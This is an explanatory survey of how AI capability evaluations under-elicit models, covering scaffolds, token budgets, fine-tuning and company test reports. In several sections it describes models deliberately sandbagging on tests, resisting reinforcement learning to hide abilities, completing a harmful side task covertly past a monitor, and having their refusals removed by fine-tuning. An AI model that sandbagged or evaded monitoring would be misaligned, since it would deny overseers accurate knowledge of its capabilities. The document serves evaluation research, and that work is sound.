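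Splitting a token budget into several short attempts helps only if each attempt is long enough to make progress on the task. On HealthBench, ten attempts beat one once the total budget reached about 23,000 tokens, while on SWE-Bench Pro this happened only between 23 and 30 million. Splitting also helped newer models less. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

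The team rescored some of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam with two stronger models to check whether judging errors had inflated the gains from splitting. The original judge had wrongly accepted one of 2,186 incorrect answers. An error rate that low could inflate a score over ten attempts by at most about half a point, so judging errors cannot explain the 19-point gain on that benchmark.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied the same choice with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. They used 14 problems without a known best solution, such as speeding up a piece of software, so they could watch the score improve throughout an attempt. They compared four AI agents with the simple alternative of starting afresh many times and keeping the best result.

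The value of starting afresh follows from a short argument. If one contestant makes n independent attempts and another makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best. The first contestant therefore wins with probability n/(n + m), which makes the odds n to m. On the Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings, odds of ten to one correspond to a lead of 400 points. The first contestant's lead is then

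400 × log₁₀(n/m)

so ten times as many independent attempts are worth 400 points on any task.

At first, several of the agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing an attempt was better than starting again. By the largest budgets, all of them were gaining less. On problems from a programming contest, the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents, so the agents' slowdown did not reflect a limit of the problems.

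Splitting a token budget into a few sessions can work better than using one long session or many short ones. On a puzzle about packing shapes, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens into three parallel sessions. This scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points higher than ten short sessions. This was only one puzzle, but a tester who had tried only one long session or only ten short ones would have underestimated the agent.

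### Changing the scaffold

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models tried 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, three times each. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, planner-actor-rater, a model takes separate roles to make a plan, carry it out and check the answer, and the checking role can ask for more work. In the third, planner-executor, the model writes a complete plan before it uses any tools.

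The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder questions. It leaves out runs that hit a technical fault in Anthropic's web tool.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

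The widest gap is 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7. But the fault occurred only with the two planning scaffolds, and if the affected runs count as wrong answers, the gap halves to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool and no text editor, so its results reflect the tools as well as how the scaffold organises the work. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores with them differed by only 1.3 points, while Haiku's differed by 26. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to control costs, and the gaps might be different with it on.

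On the harder questions, Opus had the widest gap of all, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. In software engineering, *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that a more elaborate scaffold's advantage over a simple one shrank with each stronger Qwen model but did not shrink steadily across DeepSeek models. A complex scaffold may help little if a model is too weak to use it or strong enough not to need it.

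Some of the difference between any two scaffolds' scores is due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent), then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 difficult software repairs, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of repairs, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons.

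Liu and Han did find larger effects for particular combinations of scaffold and model. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue responses that hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the difficult repairs. A tester who chose a scaffold because it worked well with one model could therefore under-elicit another.

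*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a bigger gap. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Liu and Han note that most such comparisons rest on single runs, and that some scaffolds are poorly connected to the benchmark. One scaffold they cite scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. A tester who saw only the lower score could easily attribute it to the model.

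Two scaffolds with the same average score can also succeed on different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Choosing the better scaffold for each task after the fact would have given 100%. Liu and Han's repeated runs suggest that some of the 12 differences are probably due to chance. Even then, an attacker benefits from trying a second scaffold, because it gives them another attempt at the task.

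### When extra effort adds little or does harm

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, mostly uses simple scaffolds to estimate time horizons on software tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant difference between these scaffolds and commercial coding tools, which critics had suspected would do much better. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat the ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5. Raising the budget for Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the estimate. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of a larger budget.

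Some of METR's transcripts show how a long attempt can go wrong. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it used most of its limited queries on a script that did not print the results.

More tool calls or more reasoning does not guarantee a better score. On the harder GAIA questions, models averaged 22 tool calls with ReAct and about 6 with the planner-executor scaffold, yet four of the five models scored higher with the planner-executor scaffold. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared lower and higher settings for how much a model reasons before it answers, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 runs.

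AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, hacking and mathematics. The gains on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks fit this explanation, as does the flat curve on HealthBench. Humanity's Last Exam fits less well, because a larger budget raised scores by about 8 points even without tools or feedback. The gain also depends on the starting budget. Software tasks allow checking too, but the most generous published limits already capture nearly all of the gain that McFadyen and colleagues could find with their scaffold.

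AISI and Irregular suggest that testers who cannot afford to measure the whole curve look at the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first, as larger budgets produce more successes, then rises as more of the money goes into attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible stopping point for comparing models with limited funds. That budget may be too small to rule out a capability, because an attacker who needs to break into only one valuable system can afford far more than the average cost of a success.

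## What does fine-tuning reveal that prompting misses?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike a better scaffold or a larger token budget, and it can bring out abilities that none of the testers' prompts would have shown. It can also teach the model new abilities, so a higher score after fine-tuning does not necessarily mean the model already had the ability being tested.

### Why training can work when prompts fail

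Testers mostly use two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate demonstrations (worked examples of good answers). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training process rewards the good ones, so testers need a way to score answers but don't need to write any.

A prompt helps only if the model acts on it. A model that has learned to refuse questions about viruses may refuse them however testers phrase the request, but fine-tuning can make refusal less likely. Redwood Research notes that this takes very few examples because "do not refuse" is a simple rule. Fine-tuning can also correct habits unrelated to safety, such as answering in a format the scoring software can't read, or copying how people do a task when the model could do it better another way.

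Sandbagging is harder to deal with because a model that is deliberately doing badly may also ignore a prompt to try harder. Redwood Research expects ordinary helpful-only training to remove a general reluctance to do harmful things, because that reluctance would show up in many of the training tasks. Sandbagging on a few important tests might never show up in those tasks, so testers might have to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself.

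Researchers know of few natural cases in which a model had an ability that prompts failed to reveal. They therefore train models to hide a known ability, then test how well fine-tuning recovers it.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password shows how much ability is hidden, so researchers can measure how much of it a method recovers without the password. The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

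On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, provided the model trained on it many times. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. With enough good demonstrations, the models came close to the scores they reached when given the password on every task except explaining mistakes in code. Greenblatt and colleagues think the gap on that task exists because the hidden ability came from reinforcement learning and was better than the performance shown in the demonstrations.

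The recovery also spread beyond the training examples. Demonstrations from one area of maths restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. On MMLU, the results varied by subject. Training on a kind of task the researchers had not locked did much less to restore performance on the locked tasks.

More data did not make up for poor demonstrations. Locked models fine-tuned on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their hidden ability. Testers could face this problem with any model that is better at a task than the people or models available to demonstrate it. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for some dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

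Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining mistakes, without any demonstrations. It did much worse on maths because the locked model, which was imitating a model that was very weak at maths, rarely produced a correct solution for the training to reward.

These models were probably easier to unlock than a model with a naturally hidden ability would be. In a small experiment with simple functions, models that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards. A password is a kind of prompt, so the method covers only abilities that some prompt could have brought out, not what a model could do with new tools or much longer training.

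### Looking for models that hold back

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had hidden capabilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied a team of investigators who lacked that knowledge. Another team gave the investigators five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test, and the investigators had to work out which ones.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They read transcripts, examined the models' internal activity and tried many prompts, including solved examples and irrelevant material such as Bible verses. Several prompts raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, and Cedar, one of the two that were, improved less than some of them. The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly.

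They then had another 80 person-hours and could now train the models. For each test, they fine-tuned repeatedly on one correct solution by a Claude model. This always raised Cedar's score above what it achieved with its password, and the investigators correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging. They ran out of time to try the method on hacking challenges, the only test on which the other sandbagging model, Oak, was holding back. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

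Oak's password raised its score on those challenges by only 13 points, so a tester who attributed the whole 35-point gain to sandbagging would have overestimated the sandbagging almost threefold. Honest models improved too, one by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions and another by 10 on a reasoning test. At noughts and crosses, one demonstration brought most of the models close to a perfect score, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves. The investigators also kept whichever stage of training gave the best result on the test, which tends to exaggerate gains.

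They classified two of the five models correctly. Training on a single demonstration recovered all the hidden performance every time it was tried, but it could not reliably distinguish sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the test task as a precaution, even when they don't suspect sandbagging. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why it was performing badly.

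Training on something other than the test task was less reliable. Training on a demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, but training on demonstrations from other tests did not improve Oak's. This is probably because Cedar sandbagged on many tests and Oak on only one. Training the models to comply with harmful requests removed their refusals but did not raise their scores, and it lowered them on most tests.

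That last result differs from earlier work, including *The Elicitation Game* (2025), in which training against refusals recovered hidden performance from password-locked models. According to Taylor and colleagues, the earlier experiments often used training data much closer to the test. *The Elicitation Game* also found that fine-tuning on a few examples was effective, as Taylor and colleagues did.

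Taylor and colleagues built both sandbagging models in the final game from the same Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers. Work from 2026 gives more reason for caution. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, found that further training readily unlocked older kinds of test model, including password-locked ones, but that their own strongest model resisted some of this training. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, fine-tuning raised the scores of models whose system prompts told them to sandbag, but only because it made them worse at following system prompts. The same training might not raise the scores of a model that sandbags for some other reason.

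### Eliciting an ability or teaching a new one

The gains in honest models could mean that training brought out abilities they already had, or that it taught them new ones. An attacker may need very little data or computing to bring out an existing ability, while teaching a new one usually takes more of both. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that accuracy cannot distinguish the two cases, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve with training.

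One way to tell whether fine-tuning recovered a suppressed ability or taught a new one is to compare the model with a control. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained models to stop producing stories with a twist, then trained them to do it again. These models needed far fewer examples than a control model and ended up better at it, which suggests that the first round of training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. Testers seldom have a suitable control for a large commercial model, because it would have to be similar in every way except for the ability in question.

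Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much the model absorbs from its training data. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. A loss of zero bits means that the model was certain of the answer, and a higher loss means that the answer was more surprising. The excess description length is

EDL = Σ ℓ_i − n × L

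where ℓ_i is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the trained model's average loss on new examples. It measures the surprise during training beyond what the finished model would still have felt on the same number of fresh questions.

Suppose two models each train on 100 questions with four options. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and end with a loss of 0.2 bits, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 87%. The first model needs only one example to elicit an ability it already has, so its losses add up to 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 bits. That is 1.8 bits more than the 20 bits it would total if its loss were 0.2 bits on every question. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 100 questions and averages 1.1 bits, so its total is 110 bits and its excess is 90 bits. The two models have the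 same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed 50 times as much information.

The follow-up experiments in *Bits That Count* found this pattern in several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform at a similar level, and in many cases a few bits from a single example unlocked much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured how many parameters had to be trained. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed as much as half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

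These measures can mislead if the model is also learning an answer format. A model that must write "The answer is" before each answer learns the phrase quickly, and the early drop in loss can look like the recovery of a hidden ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They also show that the result depends on the training method, so testers need to use the same method when comparing models.

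Success after fine-tuning on a small amount of data does not prove that a model already had a hidden ability. One demonstration was enough in the noughts and crosses test, but the models could have memorised a winning game. Testing them against an opponent that varied its moves would have helped to settle the question.

### When fine-tuning leaves an ability hidden

According to Redwood Research, before a developer can rely on fine-tuning to remove sandbagging, it must show that a model that would sandbag on the test would also sandbag on the training tasks, and that doing so would lower its training score. The developer must also show that the training is effective enough to stop sandbagging on the test.

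With few training tasks, the model may never sandbag during training. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for the test. If the model sandbags only on a task about collusion, and that task is in the test half, training will not correct the sandbagging. A developer might also deliberately choose training tasks unlike the test, to avoid teaching the skill it wants to measure, but the results for Oak show that this is risky.

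Even with well-matched tasks, a model that can distinguish its own writing from someone else's might copy the demonstrations during training and go back to sandbagging when it writes its own answers. One remedy is to build demonstrations that switch irregularly between the model's text and human text, so that the model cannot predict which comes next.

Training also can't reward good work that the graders fail to recognise, and people can't demonstrate work they can't do. The Llama 7B results are an example of the second problem, with a weak model as the demonstrator. People can partly make up for these limits by spending more time, such as a week preparing or checking work that a model produces in five minutes. But the best method for a model may not be one that a person would choose. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the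 human participants, so training them to imitate people could have made them worse.

Reinforcement learning avoids the need for demonstrations, but it can reward a good answer only if the model produces one. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to hold back could resist reinforcement learning in tests of biosecurity and AI research skills. Redwood Research suggests having people propose a promising approach and check whether the model follows it competently. This works only if someone can think of such an approach, and Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

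Experiments with deliberately locked models show how well a method recovers an ability that researchers have already observed, but nobody can build such a test for an ability that has never appeared.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI acknowledges in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could fine-tune the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it themselves before the release to see how dangerous it could become in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

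The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and scores on general benchmarks held up. They then used more reinforcement learning to train the model in biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with 264 hacking challenges.

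The team mainly compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold in both areas. For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3. They also compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lost on the other three. On four other tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points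 better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

In cybersecurity, the same approach achieved little. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance, and they stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed every task unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a good approach.

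Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger model, and a scaffold that generated several possible next steps and had the model choose one. Neither added more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

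The small gains may partly reflect the team's choice of methods. They used simple scaffolds and acknowledged that more elaborate ones that divide the work among several agents had done better elsewhere. Their hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. For biology, they did not restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's training data, though an attacker with enough expertise might try to.

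OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either area, and the company released gpt-oss. The group also concluded that the release would not greatly advance what open models could do in biology. The second conclusion is better supported, because the team compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rivals it had not fine-tuned, which probably exaggerated any lead gpt-oss had.

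The first conclusion depends on where the "High" threshold lies. METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and asked OpenAI for clear criteria. OpenAI said it had set internal biology thresholds in advance but did not share them. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including most of the urgent ones. The review covered only changes OpenAI could make within 14 working days. It also left out actors with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily and publishes the new weights.

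### Who can fine-tune a model?

With open weights, the attacker chooses the data, the method and the amount of training, as *A Few Steps Further* (2026) assumes in its study of defences against malicious fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues note that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove a model's safeguards. These users may not need the skill, because people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. For an open model, the score after fine-tuning is therefore more relevant than the score of the released version, which can be far too low, as the zero for gpt-oss shows.

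Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 demonstration that fine-tuning could remove safeguards from both the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open Llama 2. The paper argues that restricting open weights therefore does not fix the underlying weakness. But a company that runs a fine-tuning service can screen the training data, limit the training and keep its filters running on the finished model.

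Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could fine-tune it as freely as an open-weight model. The likelihood of theft depends on the developer's security, which capability evaluations do not measure.

A developer can fine-tune its own model at any time, so it is the first to have access to abilities that need further training. Sandbagging could also affect the developer's own work. Redwood Research notes that the same difficulties arise when a developer wants AI agents to do safety research, since a model that held back could produce poor work without anyone noticing.

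Customers who cannot fine-tune a model hosted on the developer's servers can only prompt it and build software around it. A fine-tuned score may overstate what they could achieve, especially if the training taught the model something new. The score can still help rule out a dangerous capability, because a model that fails a task even after well-matched training is unlikely to succeed for someone who can only prompt it. If the model passes, the developer still has to find out whether a prompt or a scaffold could produce the same result.

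## Do dangerous-capability evaluations under-elicit in practice?

Developers could use better scaffolds, larger token budgets and fine-tuning in every dangerous-capability evaluation, but they often use only some of them. In several cases up to mid-2025, other testers or a different scoring rule produced a much higher score than the developer first reported. The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Anthropic's latest models score close to the maximum on one of its hacking tests, so more elicitation could hardly raise that score. But the company describes no fine-tuning on dangerous tasks, and outside testers often lack the time and access to make up for what developers leave out.

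### Three examples from a critic

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, criticised the evaluations that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by June 2025. His main complaint was that the companies did not explain why their often high results meant a model was safe. He also argued that all three under-elicited their models. Testers sometimes withheld an important tool, or recorded a failure when the model gave up early or put its answer in the wrong format. Users can fix such problems, so the scores did not reflect what users could get the models to do.

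One of Stein-Perlman's three examples is Meta, which used very weak elicitation on some hacking tests. When other researchers repeated one set with better elicitation, the score rose from 5% to 100%. This may be the same benchmark as in Barnett and Thiergart's example of GPT-4 Turbo. Stein-Perlman accepts Meta's conclusion that its model was not dangerous, but the low score did not support that conclusion, because a model can score 5% on such a test with weak elicitation and still be able to do every task in it.

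On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, so changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed they weren't comparable because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but he allowed that there might be a good reason and asked the company to give it. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from elicitation rather than other differences between the two set-ups.

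Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. When it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. If the score were a simple success rate and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would be enough to produce this rise without any change to the model or prompts, since 1 − 0.85^8 is about 0.73. Whether 0.15 is too low depends on how people would use the model. In AI research they can often run it several times and keep the best result, so the higher figure is probably closer to what the model can do in practice.

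OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed only one attempt on their AI research tasks at the time. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeded much more often.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples "cherry-picked" and says that the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples prove that large errors have occurred at three companies, but they cannot show how common such errors are, because he chose them as a critic. His evidence therefore does not establish his broader conclusion that reported capabilities are substantially and sometimes massively below the true ones.

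Readers of the post disagreed about how much this matters. One wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software flaws, and that anyone who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill. Another argued that existing tests require neither long-term memory nor learning on the job, so high scores overstate how useful a model is in practice and under-elicitation is less of a problem. The second commenter may be right about the tests, but the two errors would cancel only if they were about the same size, which a developer that has measured neither cannot assume.

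### What three reports from 2025 left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*. They used STREAM, a standard for what model reports should disclose, to score the chemical and biological tests in the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two of them scored each test independently, and all three settled any disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

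Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each met at least partly by one or more reports, but no report met any of the other seven, even partly. No report described in full how the testers had elicited the model's answers, gave an example question, or stated what result would have led the company to a different conclusion. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report.

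These findings show that readers could not have told from the reports whether the scores were too low. They may not have been, because a company can elicit a model well and describe the work badly. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, and some other companies published almost nothing on the subject. Their impression is that reporting has since become more detailed.

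Reporting results from only the easier version of a test can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which helped create the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving virology problems.

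Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of the virology test. But the model's scores were high enough to raise the question of whether it was dangerous, even without further elicitation, and Google DeepMind had not said what score would worry it.

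### Which version of a model should a company test?

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, former OpenAI employee Adler (2025) argued that companies were testing the wrong models. An attacker might train a model specifically for a dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon, so he thought developers should build and test such versions themselves. Only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and he found little public evidence that it had kept the commitment. He also proposed intermediate steps for companies unwilling to go that far.

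One person who replied had worked on early dangerous-capability tests in 2022. His team expected companies to start with weaker methods and soon move on to fine-tuning, and he thought the tests would be "worse than useless" if companies never did. Nearly three years later, he was surprised that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm.

Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist when the company releases it, because people go on building better scaffolds for years. Adler agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions for internal use and do not seem to test those either. This partly answers the objection, because a developer can test the versions its staff already use even though it cannot test scaffolds that have not been built yet.

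In its August 2025 work on gpt-oss, OpenAI did the fine-tuning for biology and hacking that Adler had asked for. But it has not always tested the strongest version of a model that it sells. It did not repeat its safety evaluations with GPT-5's Pro setting, which uses extra computing to work on a problem in parallel, because it considered the results from the ordinary reasoning model a strong enough proxy. The system card for GPT-5.4 likewise covered the Thinking version but not the Pro version.

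The ordinary version is a better proxy for the Pro model on some tasks than on others. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, parallel attempts helped far more on medical questions than on software and mathematics. A Pro model has to choose one answer itself, so it would probably gain less from parallel attempts than the models in those experiments did. OpenAI could have settled the matter by rerunning a few of the tests.

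### How Anthropic tests its models in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes much more elicitation than seems to have gone into the 2025 reports, particularly for hacking. Anthropic switched off all safeguards for these tests. In one, ExploitBench, the model tries to build working exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It can earn up to 16 points for each flaw. Anthropic gave it five attempts of up to 300 turns under each of two conditions.

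In the first condition, the model could stop whenever it chose. In the second, the software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early without complete success. This raised the average score from 11.80 points to 12.61, a gain of about 5% of the available points. The improvement is small, but the method takes almost no labour and corrects one of the faults that Stein-Perlman described. The scaffold was the general one supplied with the benchmark, so one built for Claude might have done better.

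On a test that uses crashes in the Firefox browser, the model produced a complete exploit in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), so better elicitation could hardly have raised the score. But the test leaves out some of Firefox's defences, so even a perfect score would not show that the model could break into an ordinary user's browser.

Anthropic's biology tests had smaller limits. In one, Mythos 5.1 studied measurements of RNA sequences and designed new sequences that should score higher. It had two hours of computing time, a million tokens and eight attempts. In a variant, Anthropic gave it eight reports by an earlier model, with their scores, and raised the limits to 24 hours and two million tokens. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the variant. The basic test therefore understated what the model could do with more help, but the comparison does not separate the effect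 of the reports from that of the extra time and tokens.

Two million tokens is far less than the 50 million at which AISI's hacking scores were still rising. Designing RNA may need fewer tokens than breaking into a network, but two data points are too few to tell whether the RNA scores had levelled off. The card's sections on biology, hacking and AI research also describe no fine-tuning on the dangerous tasks themselves.

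A helpful-only model's score can be too low if the model is less able because of its helpful-only training or because it is an earlier snapshot. Experts who worked with an earlier, helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 noted errors of scale, guessed figures and a lack of new ideas. Anthropic suspects that some of these weaknesses were worse in that snapshot than in the finished model. It found similar weaknesses in the finished model and kept its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 is below the CB-2 threshold, but with modestly reduced confidence.

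Anthropic has stopped running its automated AI research tasks, the kind of test in Stein-Perlman's RE-Bench example, because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience using the model and on measures of how fast its research is progressing. In one newer test, CoBench, the model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and has to find the cause of a real problem that Anthropic's engineers had solved.

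Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower on CoBench than Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it tends to end its investigations sooner, but doubts that this made much difference. The company could check by telling the model to keep going, as it did on ExploitBench.

Anthropic also searched for effective prompts when it tested whether a model could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. For a fair comparison, Anthropic ran an equivalent prompt search on the older Mythos Preview, which then succeeded 15% of the time against an older monitor. Without this second search, better prompts alone could have explained the newer model's lead. Even so, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a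 limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI looked for refusals and counted them as successes to get a conservative upper limit. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 40 of the other 80 right. It scores 40% if refusals count as failures, 50% if testers exclude them, and 60% under OpenAI's rule. A developer that compares the 60% with a danger threshold will not mistake a refusal for inability.

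This rule makes comparisons between models harder, because a newer model can score higher just by refusing more. It also corrects only for refusals, so if a better scaffold would have helped the model with the 40 questions it attempted and got wrong, the true limit is above 60%.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, making it the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI explained before the release that a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Because "Critical" is the highest category, under-elicitation could no longer cause OpenAI to rate the model too low for hacking.

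The evidence on Google DeepMind is older, dating from 2025, and does not show how the company tests its models now. It consists mainly of the recalculated AI research score and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, which gave results for six multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind also mentioned open-ended testing by experts but, as Stein-Perlman noted, did not publish the results.

The table shows what each company is known to have done. A dash means these cases include no documented example of the step, though the company may still take it.

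| | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025–2026 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
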